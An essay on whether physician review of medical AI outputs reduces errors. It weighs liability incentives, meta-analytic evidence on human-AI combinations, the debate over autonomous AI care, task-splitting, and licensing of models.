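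Suppose a tool recommends biopsies for 100 lumps that a doctor thinks are benign, and 10 of them are cancers. If the doctor follows the tool every time, 90 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, but few of them are likely to sue. If the doctor overrules it every time, 10 patients have a delayed diagnosis and medical records showing that the doctor dismissed a warning. Deferring to the tool is therefore legally safer, even though the doctor is right about 90 of the 100 lumps. But a doctor who always defers corrects none of the tool's errors, so patients get the same decisions as they would without a reviewer.

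This argument is about incentives, and the thyroid case illustrates it without measuring how often doctors give in for legal reasons. The law is also unsettled. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper on diabetes care, says that a court might hold the physician responsible because the physician makes the final decision and is expected to verify the output. A hospital could share liability if it used an untested tool or failed to train its staff, and a developer could be liable for a flawed model. The paper calls for guidance on how to divide responsibility among them.

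Expecting physicians to verify outputs they cannot check makes little sense. A cardiologist can reasonably be held responsible for not ordering a scan after an alert. But if the model wrongly clears a patient whose tracing looks normal, the cardiologist could not have caught the error by reading the tracing more carefully.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) goes further and calls this kind of oversight symbolic, for three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer can't detect harms that fall on particular combinations of groups, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent serious scrutiny. In many poorer countries, one clinician cares for so many patients that continuous review is unrealistic.

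A single doctor usually sees too few patients to tell whether a model misses more cases in one group than in another. If a model misses 5% of cases in one group and 10% in another, and a doctor sees 20 people with the disease from each group in a year, the doctor can expect one miss in the first group and two in the second. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance, even if every miss came to light. A hospital that pooled thousands of cases could detect it, but only if it recorded which group each patient belonged to.

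Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one voice in a discussion, that communities be able to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move to the organizations that design and deploy them. The first proposal still depends on clinicians' judgment, so it doesn't help much with a signal they can't see. The other two could work for outputs clinicians can't check, since a community board or a hospital can act on error rates without knowing which patients got the wrong result.

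The legal scholar Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, also thinks providers are poorly prepared for the share of governance that now falls to them. He wants performance standards that account for differences among reviewers and their situations. For the FDA, that would mean assessing a model together with its reviewers.

### Four conditions for useful review

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen are more hopeful in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which summarizes their commentary, review can protect patients if clinicians know the system and have time to assess its outputs, the authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Their framework covers a system from purchase to retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

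The failures in the *BMJ* and *Lancet* articles are quite consistent with a lack of these conditions. A doctor who risks a lawsuit for every override has little real authority, and a doctor with 80 patients to see has no time. The disagreement is partly about whether hospitals will ever provide these conditions, especially if they bought the model to save time.

Clinician review of an uncheckable task can fail even when all four conditions hold, because a cardiologist using the ECG model would still have no basis for overriding it. The fourth condition could help if it includes ordering another test, such as an echocardiogram, but no test can check a forecast.

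### Would patients do better without the reviewer?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and others made the opposite case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They claim that AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also claim that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI, so a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they think superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

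Some of the writers have money at stake. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla, another of the writers, as the chief executive of a health technology company. The American Medical Association, which insists that physicians stay in the loop, represents a profession that autonomous AI could displace. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are good reasons to look at the evidence directly.

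*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results from different tasks were compared using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a score 2.3 points lower.

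| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, when that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better one, in tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
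| The better one, in tasks that create content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people on average, but in experiments where AI alone outperformed people alone, people with AI did worse than AI alone. This supports Emanuel and colleagues. The experiments are also old enough that today's models would probably outperform people more often.

One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates why a person working with an AI can be more or less accurate than the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, with the same interface and the same pool of participants. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Compared with the AI alone, people with the AI made four more errors per 100 cases on the hotel reviews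 and 17 fewer on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A cardiologist reading an ECG that looks normal is in a much worse position than the people judging hotel reviews, because if she can't see the signal, she can do no better than overrule the model at random. On the narrow question of whether the tracing suggests a weak heart, Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that the clinician should not be able to overrule the model. Doctors would still have to decide who gets an echocardiogram and what treatment suits the patient.

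The averages are much less useful for predicting what will happen with a particular product. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation between results. Whether the participants were experts made no significant difference, and neither did explanations or confidence scores. More than 95% of the systems gave people the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

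The baseline also depends on hindsight, because researchers could tell whether people or AI did better by using the right answers to every case. A hospital that wants to remove its reviewers has to know beforehand that the AI does better than people on that hospital's patients. When clinicians cannot check the task, finding this out takes an audit or years of follow-up.

A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers a more optimistic explanation for the losses. Most of the experiments never told people whether their decisions were right. Those that did had somewhat better results, and AI explanations were associated with gains when people got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because the studies differed in many other ways. If the lack of feedback does explain the losses,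 providing it would improve human review, but clinicians rarely get prompt feedback on outputs they can't check.

Doctors don't lower AI's performance in every medical study. Fraser cites a randomized experiment in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases. Those who used GPT-4 scored 43%, those without it scored 37%, and GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, another commentary from 2026, accepts that AI alone can outperform people using AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

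Written cases don't test whether a model can gather the information it needs from a patient. This matters a great deal for AI-only care, where the patient is the model's user. In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using language models from 2024 did far worse than the models did on their own. Emanuel and colleagues would need evidence from real patients to show that newer models have solved this problem.

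### Better processes, better care?

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji replies that decades of efforts to improve hospitals often improved the processes of care without patients doing any better. Health researchers traditionally measure the quality of care by its structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (such as whether doctors order the recommended tests) and outcomes. Most of the studies that favor AI also measure processes, and many use simulated patients.

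His main example is the Kenyan trial, where AI improved the notes but, in his words, "did not affect" treatment failure. This slightly overstates the result, because the trial was compatible with a fairly large benefit as well as a small harm. But he is still right that a model that picks the recommended test more often than a physician hasn't yet been shown to keep people healthier.

The same objection applies to the reviewer, since counting how often a doctor signs off an output or how many drafts a doctor edits also measures a process. Anyone who defends clinician review as a safety measure needs to show that patients do better with it than without it, and the detection experiments give little reason to assume this. Ranji asks for real-world comparisons that measure outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harms. To settle the dispute, such a study would have to include care by AI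 alone, which is hard to justify ethically until there is good reason to think it is at least as safe.

The AMA's case rests less on accuracy. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that he doubts whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The framework the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society describes physicians' lasting duties as human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology. In a survey cited by EMARKETER, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI recommendations. This shows that the view is widely held among physicians, but it isn't evidence about whether they or AI systems make fewer mistakes.

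### Splitting the work

Hospitals can divide work between doctors and AI instead of having a doctor review everything or removing doctors altogether. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments they analyzed assigned people and AI separate parts in advance. The combined result was positive (0.22) but could easily be due to chance. The Swedish mammography trial is a stronger example, since the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each image.

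*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on psychological testing methods for medical AI, proposes that evaluators predict how likely the model is to fail on each case. The hospital would accept outputs when success looks clear, reject them when failure looks likely, and send only the borderline cases to a clinician. This could save a lot of reviewing time if errors are predictable. It works badly when performance varies for unexplained reasons, because some errors will be among the cases that looked safe, and no clinician will see them.

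Licensing would allow some AI to work without a reviewer. According to Axios, the FDA considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, in a discussion paper published the same week as the *JAMA* article. Axios also expects autonomous AI care to grow quickly in Utah with little regulation.

The comparison with physicians has some appeal, because doctors practise without anyone checking every decision they make. Regulators rely on exams, years of supervised work and the power to take the licence away. A licensed model could likewise start under supervision on a narrow set of tasks, and lose its licence if its results were poor.

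An exam would be the easiest part of a clinician's qualification to copy, but the least informative, because a model hasn't also trained on hospital wards. Supervised work is more useful, but supervisors can't grade output they can't check. For the ECG model, supervision would require giving echocardiograms to a sample of patients, including some the model had cleared.

A model can also serve far more patients than a doctor. A blind spot that harms one patient in 1,000 would harm two people if a doctor with 2,000 patients had it, and 10,000 if a model serving ten million did. Doctors tend to have different blind spots, so a colleague may notice the mistake, whereas every copy of a model has the same one. A licence for a model would therefore need a higher standard for rare errors than a licence for a person, and it would have to lapse or be renewed when the developer changed the model.

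### A dispute about facts and a dispute about responsibility

Toro-Tobon and colleagues and Emanuel and colleagues largely agree that doctors often fail to correct AI. But the first group objects to making doctors guarantee a product that somebody else made, while the second would let the AI work without a doctor's review. Van de Sande and colleagues dispute the premise, because they think review works under the right conditions.

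Researchers can answer much of this by measuring, for each task, whether reviewers remove more errors than they add, whether giving them more time or authority changes that, and whether patients do as well without review. The answers will probably differ between a discharge summary, which a doctor who knows the patient can correct, and an AI reading of a normal-looking ECG, which the doctor cannot check.

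No experiment can determine who should compensate a patient after a wrong output, or whether patients are entitled to have a person make the decision. Even if a trial showed that a model harms as many people with clinician review as without it, the AMA could still want a physician in charge because patients deserve someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could still want the hospital and the developer to compensate patients who are harmed.

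A hospital can accept the AMA's reason and keep a doctor in charge of decisions that rest on an output the doctor can't check. But it can't then count the doctor's signature as a way of reducing errors. If the law makes the doctor liable for the model's mistakes, it penalizes someone who couldn't have prevented them and gives the developer and the hospital, which could have tested the model, less reason to do so.
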